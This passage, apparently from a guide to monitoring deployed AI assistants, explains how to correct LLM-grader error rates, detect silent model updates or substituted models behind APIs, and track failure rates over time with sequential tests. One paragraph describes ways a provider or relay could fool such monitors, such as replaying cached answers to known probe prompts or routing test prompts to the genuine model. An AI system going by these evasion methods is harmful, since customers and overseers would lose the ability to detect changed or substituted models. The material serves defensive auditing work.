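Graders in real use have this problem too. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models that look for false references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are false, about 24 out of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education, runs 21 automated graders on its production traffic. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that even a 1% false-positive rate hid the real failures among false alarms and overloaded the staff who reviewed the flags. The company made its graders more lenient and checked them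 against a set of severe failures that they should always catch.

In the study of policy violations, experts who reviewed wrongly flagged items usually found them borderline rather than harmless. A rising number of flags may therefore be a sign that something is getting worse, even if the measured rate is wrong.

### Correcting the reported rate

If a company knows how often its grader errs, it can work backwards to the true failure rate. The grader flags real failures at its catch rate and good answers at its false-positive rate, so

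observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (catch rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.5895% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.1%, which is correct. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for models that grade other models.

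The company doesn't know the two error rates exactly. It has to estimate them from answers that people have also graded, and this adds uncertainty. Rewritten in terms of failures, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use is

variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/g + p² c(1 − c)/b ] / (c − f)²

Here r is the observed rate among n answers, and p is the corrected failure rate. The false-positive rate f comes from g answers that people judged good, and the catch rate c comes from b answers that people judged bad.

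Suppose people checked 2,000 good answers, of which the grading model had wrongly flagged 10, and 200 bad ones, of which it had caught 180. If the model grades 100,000 answers and the estimated share of bad ones is 0.1%, the standard error is 0.18 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 0.45%.

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate. By chance, the grader could easily have flagged 6 or 14 of the 2,000 good answers instead of 10. The corrected failure rate would be 0.32% with 6 flags, and below zero, which is impossible, with 14. Grading a million more answers with the model would hardly reduce the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, then using the remaining human effort on whichever error rate contributes more to the uncertainty. In this case, people should check more good answers.

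The company would do better here without the grader. If people graded 2,000 random answers, they would expect to find two failures, and the standard error would be 0.07 percentage points, less than half as large as with the grader. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected model grader does better than human grading alone. It tends to do worse when failures are much rarer than false alarms, as they are in this example.

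The grader is more useful as a filter. People could read all 590 flagged answers, which would take about 20 hours at two minutes each, and confirm the 90 real failures. They could then read 3,000 random answers that the grader had passed. About three times in four, they would find no failures and could be 95% confident that the grader had missed no more than about 100. In that case, they would estimate between 90 and about 190 failures in the batch, a much narrower range than the formula gives. This is stratified sampling, with the answers grouped by the grader's verdict.

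### Graders that miss failures, and corrections that expire

Some graders err in the other direction by missing failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught only about a fifth of the failures by agents that carry out transactions for customers. If such a grader never raised a false alarm and reported a failure rate of 10%, the true rate would be about 50%. On one set of conversations the grader flagged nothing, and no formula can derive an upper limit on the failure rate from that result. A company whose grader reports no failures should therefore have people read some of the answers before concluding that there are none.

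The correction also becomes unstable as a grader gets worse. The formula divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this difference for graders of multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, the difference for one grader was 0.53 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5, but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3.

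Using the same grader error rates for both models saved human work, but in biology it led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler advises measuring a grader's error rates separately for each model before applying the same rates to both. For the furniture shop, new weights therefore make the old grader correction doubtful, as well as the old test results.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when a shift in inputs changes the share of good answers, if the grader's error rates depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. That condition may often fail. The shop's grader probably catches wrong delivery dates more often than wrong refunds. If damage claims rose from a tenth of the traffic to half, its overall catch rate would fall, even though the grader hadn't changed.

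*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes fixing this by estimating the error rates separately for different groups of answers, which takes more human labels because each group needs its own. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the correction with methods that get more precision from the same labels. One of these methods starts from the human grades and uses the model's grades only to refine them. Fiedler found that it performed better with weak graders.

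All of these methods treat the human grades as correct. Zhao cites an experiment in which people missed some of the models' wrong answers, particularly to hard questions. The shop could have two employees grade each refund decision independently and settle any disagreements by consulting the written refund rules. It should also record which version of the rules and of the grader produced each result, because a change to a stricter grader could otherwise be mistaken for a decline in the assistant's performance.

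Weapons sampling likewise assumes that engineers will recognise a defect when they draw a defective unit. *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items* points out that this takes careful test design, especially when the test destroys the unit and engineers get only one chance to see it work. Grading an AI assistant's answer doesn't destroy it, so if the shop later discovers a new kind of failure or gets a better grader, it can grade the old conversations again, provided its privacy rules allowed it to keep them.

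## Detecting unannounced changes to a model

After an unannounced update, the furniture shop's graded samples come from a configuration that no longer exists, so the shop can't test it further. Because the shop rents the model, it can't inspect the weights to find out whether an update has happened. It can keep sending the same prompts to the endpoint and check whether the answers still resemble the old ones. This takes no grader, because the shop is comparing answers with each other rather than checking whether they are correct.

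### The argument over GPT-4

In 2023, many users suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse to save money, which the company denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. OpenAI had labelled the versions by date, so the update was not silent.

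The first edition of the study tested only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical reply, added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. On this reading, GPT-4 had never been able to tell primes from composites, and the update had only changed its usual guess.

The revised edition used 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version again called nearly everything composite, but the March version got 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites right, so it was not just guessing "prime". The revised edition and the reply probably disagree because they used different numbers. More than half of the composites in the range are even, but the reply left out any with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognise these easy composites but not harder ones.

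The programming results were also ambiguous. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran correctly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. The update therefore helped people who read the code but harmed companies that fed it straight into other software. The reply similarly argues that a model can keep an ability and still break a product by behaving differently. That July, OpenAI wrote that most metrics had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as quoted in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

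Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between the March and June versions. When they ran the same version twice, only 3% of the answers differed for March and 7% for June. Without those repeat runs, they could not have told how much of the 27% was ordinary variation.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test measures how plausible it is that two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Suppose the shop asked the endpoint ten times last month to name a colour for a sofa, and got grey nine times and green once. Today it asks ten more times and gets grey three times and green seven times. The shop mixes the 20 answers, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and repeats this thousands of times. About 2% of the random splits produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

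That 2% is the p-value. If it is below a limit the shop chose beforehand, commonly 5% or 1%, the shop concludes that the endpoint has changed. Statisticians call this a permutation test. It works with any measure of the difference between two sets, so it can also handle answers longer than one word.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a measure for longer texts. The customer needs only the endpoint's text and a set of answers to compare it with. For an open model, the customer can generate these from the published weights; for a closed one, they can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, a form of "maximum mean discrepancy", is

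distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If nothing has changed, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance between the sets is close to zero.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. With 25 prompts and about ten short answers to each, the median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The false-alarm rate was 5%. The test was much weaker at detecting mild quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three in four swaps between closely related Llama models.

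Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that alter the answers. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so occasional checks are cheap but hourly ones are expensive.

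### Reading the probabilities behind one word

With each token, some endpoints also return the 5 to 20 most likely tokens and the logarithms of their probabilities. Comparing these lists over time might show that the probability of "grey" had fallen from 62% to 58%, whereas a single answer of "grey" shows only which token the software drew.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test on these lists. The customer repeatedly sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return. The statistic is

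S = (1/m) Σ |a_i − b_i|

where a_i and b_i are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two sets of answers, and m is the number of different tokens listed. A permutation test turns S into a p-value. Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate with the server's load even when the model stays the same. The letter "x" has nothing to do with the customer's business, but further training or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, so almost any prompt will show a small effect.

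The researchers tested the sensitivity of log-probability tracking on 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. Some versions had received a single step of extra training, and others had lost most of their weights. They scored each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a quiz of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,000, whereas Model Equality Testing required the deletion of half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a light form of training that changes the weights very little.

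At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly sampling costs about $0.14, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing and $332 for the algebra quiz. These costs cover one answer to each prompt every hour, so comparing ten answers with ten others takes 20 hours of data.

The drawback is that most endpoints don't return the log-probabilities the method needs. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers' models, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own service.

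### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to monitor 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, though not every endpoint for the whole period. They compared each 24 hours of answers with the next 24. They counted a suspected change when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

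| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with open weights, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Open models also seem to have changed more often. Azure, xAI and OpenAI, which presumably account for the closed models, had 3 changes in 11.3 years of combined tracking, or about one every four years. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5 years, or about one a year. Although anyone can download an open model and keep it unchanged, a customer who rents one from a host has no guarantee that it will stay the same.

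The true number of changes is unknown. The strict threshold would have excluded small changes, and two of the 37 detected changes may be duplicates because they occurred on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed.

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about changes they had noticed. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The replies did not confirm or rule out any particular change.

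### Prompts on which the model is almost undecided

Most endpoints return only text. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed B3IT, short for Black-Box Border Input Tracking. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place. If the scores of the two tokens differ by d, and T is the temperature, the first token's probability is

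p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

Suppose an update raises d by 0.02. At a temperature of 0.01, the first token's probability on a tied prompt rises from 50% to 88%, a change that a few answers can reveal. If d was 1 before the update, the model picks the first token almost every time at that temperature, both before and after. At a temperature of 1, the probability rises only from 50% to 50.5%, even on the tied prompt. The paper proves more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become easier to detect on tied prompts and harder to detect on all others.

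Exact ties are fairly common because computers round the scores. Without rounding, they would almost never happen. To find them, the customer sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps the prompts that produce more than one answer. The customer then records 50 answers to each of five of these prompts as a reference.

Each later check takes three new answers per prompt. For each prompt, it computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each answer's share, and then averages these distances over the prompts. If the reference answers were half "grey" and half "green" and all three new ones are "grey", the distance for that prompt is 0.5. With an even split, three answers match by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

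B3IT detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.9, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking was slightly more accurate than B3IT, so a customer who can see the probabilities has little reason to use B3IT instead.

Chauvin and colleagues looked for nearly tied prompts on 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% after a longer search that also covered models that reason before answering. The method fails when an endpoint hides the reasoning, because the customer can't see the first token.

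In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints from an earlier selection once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is equivalent to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the study of 189 endpoints, but the trial was short and covered different endpoints. One of the eight changes matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, so customers could have learned of it without testing. According to the entry, the company began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters on 29 January.

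### Resellers that may serve a cheaper model

Some customers buy access through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to other companies' models. A dishonest relay could charge for an expensive model and serve a cheap one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this. The test needs only text from the relay and from a trusted source of the claimed model, such as the developer's own endpoint.

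The test uses five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, for instance of numbers or colours, because models have favourites that differ from one model to the next. The customer sends each prompt 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers from the trusted endpoint. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from what two identical endpoints would be expected to give, produces a p-value for each prompt. The five p-values are then combined through

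C = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p_j))

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum behind this average, while one of 0.001 adds about 318 before the sum is divided by five. If four prompts give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005. A simple average of the p-values would be 0.4, which would obscure the result from the one prompt that distinguishes the two models.

Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 recent models for another. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, counting both honest service and substitution. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 for the stored answers. In simulations where the relay replaced the model in half of the requests, the estimate of that share was typically off by about six percentage points. These were controlled experiments,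 so they don't show how often commercial relays cheat.

An honest relay can also fail the test. The researchers kept the right model and changed only its settings or system prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, but other models often failed after some of these changes. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as a new persona. A customer whose relay fails should therefore ask about its configuration before accusing it of fraud.

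### A change is not a decline

None of these tests measures whether the answers have become worse. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that detected a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In the study of 189 endpoints, one change at Chutes seems to have affected only how tokens were converted into text.

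The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of Llama on programming problems, the distance between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their accuracies. Some pairs were far apart only because they failed in different ways.

After an alarm, the shop therefore has to grade some answers, starting with those where mistakes would do the most harm. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) propose that customers write down how the model must behave, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that fails. In their exploratory trials, tests aimed at particular risks found declines that did not show up in overall scores. The shop can block an update only if the provider still offers the old version. Otherwise, it could have employees decide refunds until it has graded a new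 sample.

A monitor that raises no alarm doesn't prove that a model is safe either. An unchanged model keeps its old faults, and fixed prompts can't detect a shift in what customers ask. A monitor that checks only the first token might miss a provider shortening its answers at busy times. Other faults affect too few requests to be caught reliably. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server on about one day in six. A more sensitive test also raises more false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 a year unless the customer corrected for repeated testing.

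A provider could also evade the tests by treating known prompts differently. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that it could store its old answers to the monitoring prompts and keep returning them, and the letter "x" sent every hour would be easy to spot. Miao and colleagues point out that a relay could send suspected test prompts to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a more elaborate trick, in which the provider tunes a new configuration until it matches the old one on the prompts that testers are likely to use. B3IT's prompts are harder to predict because each customer can search for a private set, though a stream of one-token requests might still look unusual.

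### The record that a weapons refit leaves

NNSA both maintains the warheads and runs the surveillance, so weapons engineers can check its records to see which warheads were refitted and when, without a statistical test. A refit also leads to new sampling, as NNSA planned for the W80-4.

AI customers rarely get such a record. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies disclose about changes to the models they offer. Eight published a changelog, but only two marked safety-relevant changes. Only two published a list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the company's published safety evaluation. One author did the scoring and the other then checked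 the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable, but the finding on verification was the same for every company.

Six of the nine also had terms of service restricting benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent tests. The shop should read its contract before monitoring the endpoint.

Better records are technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a hash, a code computed from the version's contents that changes when they do. OpenAI returns a code called a system fingerprint with some of its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 readings over two months and found that none of the six model names they followed was stable enough to rely on, including names tied to a date. The study of 189 endpoints detected no changes at OpenAI, but the two results are compatible if most of the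 configuration changes behind the new codes barely affected the answers.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers disclose every change to system prompts, tools, routing and similar components within a fixed time, and repeat their full evaluations when a model's abilities shift by more than a set amount. These disclosures would give customers something close to a refit record. Without one, the shop can respond to an alarm as it would to notice of a refit, by closing the lot and drawing a new sample. Log-probability tracking compares one day with the next, so it can also date a large change to within about a day. The shop can then work out which of its graded conversations belong to the old lot.

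## Tracking a failure rate over time

When a change closes one lot, the furniture shop starts grading conversations from the next. Suppose it grades 50 delivery questions a day, and the assistant normally gets 1% of them wrong. The shop wants to know quickly if the failure rate triples to 3%, but it can't investigate after every unlucky day.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing is wrong. A team that runs such a test every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). The chance of at least one in the first two weeks is 51%.

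Pooling each day's results with earlier ones and testing the pool does not solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this with an ordinary confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but when they checked it after every new observation, the share of runs with at least one error soon rose well above 10%.

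The shop could divide the 5% among the days of the year and run each test at the 0.014% level. This would keep the yearly risk of a false alarm below 5%. But tests that reuse the same pool largely repeat one another, so the correction is stricter than necessary and would miss real declines.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts, which Walter Shewhart, a Bell engineer, introduced in the 1920s. An inspector plots the failure rate of each day's sample and investigates when it rises above

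limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the normal failure rate and n is the size of the sample. For the shop, with p = 1% and n = 50, the limit is 5.2%, so three failures in a day raise an alarm.

With this limit, the shop would get about five false alarms a year, because counts of rare failures are lopsided. If daily failure rates followed a bell curve, it would get about one every two years. The shop could raise the alarm only at four or more failures in a day, but then it would take 16 days on average to notice a rise in the failure rate to 3%. The chart is slow because it uses only one day's results at a time. Two failures a day for a week would be strong evidence that the system had gotten worse, but would never raise an alarm.

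### Wald's test

A sequential test adds up the evidence after every observation and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The method came from weapons trials. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. He was studying how often anti-aircraft fire would hit an approaching dive bomber, and he wanted a preset rule for ending a trial early.

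*Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes a later account by W. Allen Wallis, who directed a wartime group of statisticians at Columbia University. Wallis recalled that trials of new ordnance took thousands of rounds, although an experienced officer could often see much sooner that a design was very good or very bad. He and the economist Milton Friedman worked on the problem, then gave it to Abraham Wald. Wald first guessed that sequential tests would be less powerful than the existing ones, but within days he phoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to make them.

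The method stayed secret for part of the war, and Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Thousands of wartime production plants used the method for quality control, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*. Dodge and Romig had a similar plan in 1929, in which inspectors drew a second sample only when the first was borderline.

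Wald's test compares two failure rates, here 1% and 3%. Each result changes a running score by

ln(probability of the result at 3% / probability of the result at 1%)

A failure is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, so it adds ln 3 = 1.099. A pass is slightly less likely at 3%, so it subtracts 0.0204. If α is the acceptable risk of condemning a good system and β the acceptable risk of clearing a bad one, the limits are

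condemn at ln((1 − β) / α), clear at ln(β / (1 − α))

With both risks at 5%, the limits are +2.944 and −2.944. A run of 145 passes lowers the score to −2.96 and clears the assistant, while three straight failures raise it to 3.30 and lead to its rejection. Most tests are less clear-cut, as in this example, where the assistant fails five times.

| Conversation that fails | Passes so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
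| 40th | 39 | 0.30 |
| 60th | 58 | 1.01 |
| 90th | 87 | 1.52 |
| 110th | 106 | 2.23 |
| 125th | 120 | 3.04 |

The shop rejects the assistant at the fifth failure. If only the 40th conversation had failed, the shop would have cleared the assistant at the 200th, because it takes about 54 passes to offset one failure.

For the same two risks, a plan with a fixed sample size would need about 520 conversations and allow up to nine failures. Wald's test needs about 300 on average if the true rate is 1%, and about 230 if it is 3%. A single test can run longer than 520 conversations, especially when the true rate is near 2%. According to Wojton and colleagues, a US military handbook therefore advises testers to budget for the longest test they would allow, not for the average.

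### A score that forgets good news

Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but the shop has to keep monitoring. If the shop kept adding to the same score, 100 days of normal results would lower it to about −46. If the failure rate then rose to 3%, the score would need another 70 days just to get back to zero.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

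new score = max(0, old score + change)

A long good record therefore does not offset later failures. The shop raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but slows detection. The table compares several rules for 50 graded conversations a day. The figures for the cumulative sum are approximate.

| Alarm rule | False alarms a year at 1% | Average days to detect a rise to 3% |
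|---|---|---|
| 2 or more failures in a day | 33 | 2.2 |
| 3 or more failures in a day | 5 | 5.3 |
| 4 or more failures in a day | 0.6 | 16 |
| Cumulative sum above 3.0 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Cumulative sum above 4.8 | 1 | 6.4 |

For the delivery questions, a limit of 4.8 looks best. It takes about a day longer to detect a rise than the three-failure rule but raises a fifth as many false alarms. If the shop answers 900 delivery questions a day, a rise to 3% causes 18 extra wrong answers daily, or about 115 before the alarm. Where each mistake costs more, as with refunds, a lower limit may be worthwhile despite the extra false alarms. Detecting a rise sooner while also reducing false alarms requires grading more conversations or grading them more accurately.

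### Confidence sequences

Wald's test and the cumulative sum both require testers to choose an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one beforehand. A confidence sequence estimates the failure rate without those choices. It gives a range that is updated after every result, with a stated chance that the range contains the true rate at all times, no matter how often testers check it.

The reasoning is easiest to follow as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is 1%. Each failure triples the gambler's money, and each pass costs about 2% of it. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c. An alarm that goes off when the money reaches $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even after ten years of daily checks. The logarithm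 of the money is Wald's score.

To get a confidence sequence, the gambler bets against every possible failure rate, and the range consists of the rates against which the money is still below the limit. In a simple version, the gambler spreads the stake evenly over all the alternatives. After k failures in n conversations, the range then contains every rate m for which

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × m^k × (1 − m)^(n − k) > δ / (n + 1)

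where δ is the acceptable chance of ever being wrong. After 15 failures in 500 conversations, with δ = 5%, the range runs from 1.0% to 6.7%. An ordinary 95% interval would run from 1.7% to 4.9%, but it is valid only if the shop had planned to look once, after 500 conversations. Wald's score would already be 6.6, far past its limit, because it stakes everything on a single alternative. More refined confidence sequences are narrower than this one, though some extra width is the price of looking at any time.

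Betting has two other advantages. If the shop tracks five kinds of request with five separate bets, it can average the gamblers' money and still raise an alarm at $20, even if the results are related. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that this needs no correction for multiple tests. The drawback is that if only one kind of request goes wrong, its gambler may need nearly $100 to raise the alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same kind of mathematics to let a tester choose the next cases based on earlier results and so concentrate on a suspected weakness.

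The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real streams of forecasts through alarms of this kind, and the alarms went off in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends publishing how often an alarm goes off on clean data and checking whether successive results depend on one another. The shop could measure this false-alarm rate by running its alarm on a few months of past results that it has good reason to think were normal. If bad days tend to cluster, for instance when a warehouse closes for stocktaking, the real false-alarm rate will be higher than the formula gives.

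### Harmful and harmless shifts

Many changes in what users ask do no damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore designed an alarm that responds only when failures increase. The developer first uses a labelled sample to set an upper bound U on the failure rate under normal conditions. After release, a confidence sequence gives a lower bound L on the rate in service, and the alarm goes off when

L > U + tolerance

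The tolerance is the increase in the failure rate that the developer is willing to ignore. In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised the failure rate enough to trigger the alarm, although to a person it looks like one of the mildest. In another experiment, fog in photographs was consistently harmful only at the highest of three levels. An alarm that responded to any change in the images would have gone off in the harmless cases too.

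When conditions keep changing, the basic version tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a recent rise in failures in a long-running service. Suppose an assistant fails 1% of the time for 10,000 graded conversations and 3% of the time afterwards, and the tolerance is an increase of one percentage point. The average does not reach 2% until after another 10,000 graded conversations. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every observation, so that a long good record does not hide a recent decline. This version no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) takes a related approach in which the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

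*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that bets on how unusual each new case is. For each one, it calculates the share of earlier cases on which the model's error was larger. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so a gambler can profit only if the shares start to cluster. When the mix of inputs changes, the monitor gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones, so it can avoid raising an alarm over a mild change in the mix but still respond when the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. A separate monitor tracks only the inputs, which helps identify the cause of an alarm.

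Prinster and colleagues tested the method on data from a US survey of medical spending. When the mix of people changed harmlessly, the weighted monitor avoided the unnecessary alarms that an unweighted one raised. When the relationship itself changed, their method took 116 observations on average to detect it, compared with 537 for the earlier method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm set at 1% for both. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods had to guarantee only an average of 20,000 observations between false alarms, with delays of 102 and 111 observations. The tests used tables of numbers and small images, so they are weak evidence about chatbots. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected their theory, which originally lacked a necessary assumption, but the correction did not affect the experiments.

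The furniture shop's bad hinges changed only the mix of requests. An alarm on the overall failure rate should eventually go off, but one that fully adjusted for the new mix would not. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) similarly takes the number of loan defaults each month as given and tests whether a model that predicts defaults still separates risky loans from safe ones correctly. A bank that wanted warning of a general rise in defaults would need another monitor. The shop should track both the overall rate, for its customers' sake, and the rate for each kind of request, to find the cause.

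### When correct answers arrive late or never

To use any of these methods, the shop has to know which answers were wrong. If it checks a promised delivery date against its order system, it can grade the answer the same day. If it waits to see when the van arrives, the grade may come three weeks later, which delays the alarm by three weeks and raises the number of extra wrong answers before it from about 115 to about 490. Wojton and colleagues mention the same difficulty in weapons trials, where the next test can come before the last one has been scored.

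Late results can also mislead. A customer whose van fails to appear complains at once, while the shop may record a pass only after the delivery period has ended. If the shop enters results as they arrive, the failures come first and the score rises even when the failure rate hasn't changed. The shop should wait until it knows the outcome of every sampled conversation from a given day, then enter that day's results together.

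When people can grade only a few answers, a grading model can help. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas in this way. At each step, their monitor receives one case with a correct answer and 15 without. A second model supplies the missing answers. The monitor then estimates the failure rate as

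estimate = η × (rate by the model's answers on the 15) + (true result on the 1) − η × (result by the model's answer on the 1)

The last two terms correct the grading model's bias on average, even if the model grades poorly. The weight η falls when the model's recent grades have predicted the true grades poorly.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average failure rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for one that used only the correct answers. The grading model therefore shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 220. In a comparison of five grading models, better ones helped more, with the average time to alarm ranging from step 450 with GPT-4.1 to step 509 with the weakest.

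These gains are modest, and the default setting was lenient, allowing up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays. In a test on images, a monitor that used no correct answers did not raise an alarm before the experiment ended. Even one human grade per step was therefore valuable, and an operator that never learns any correct answers has no sound basis for an alarm on its failure rate.

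### How often to test

The NIST survey by Rao and colleagues leaves open when tests should be run. Workshop participants wondered whether to test on a schedule or in response to particular events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

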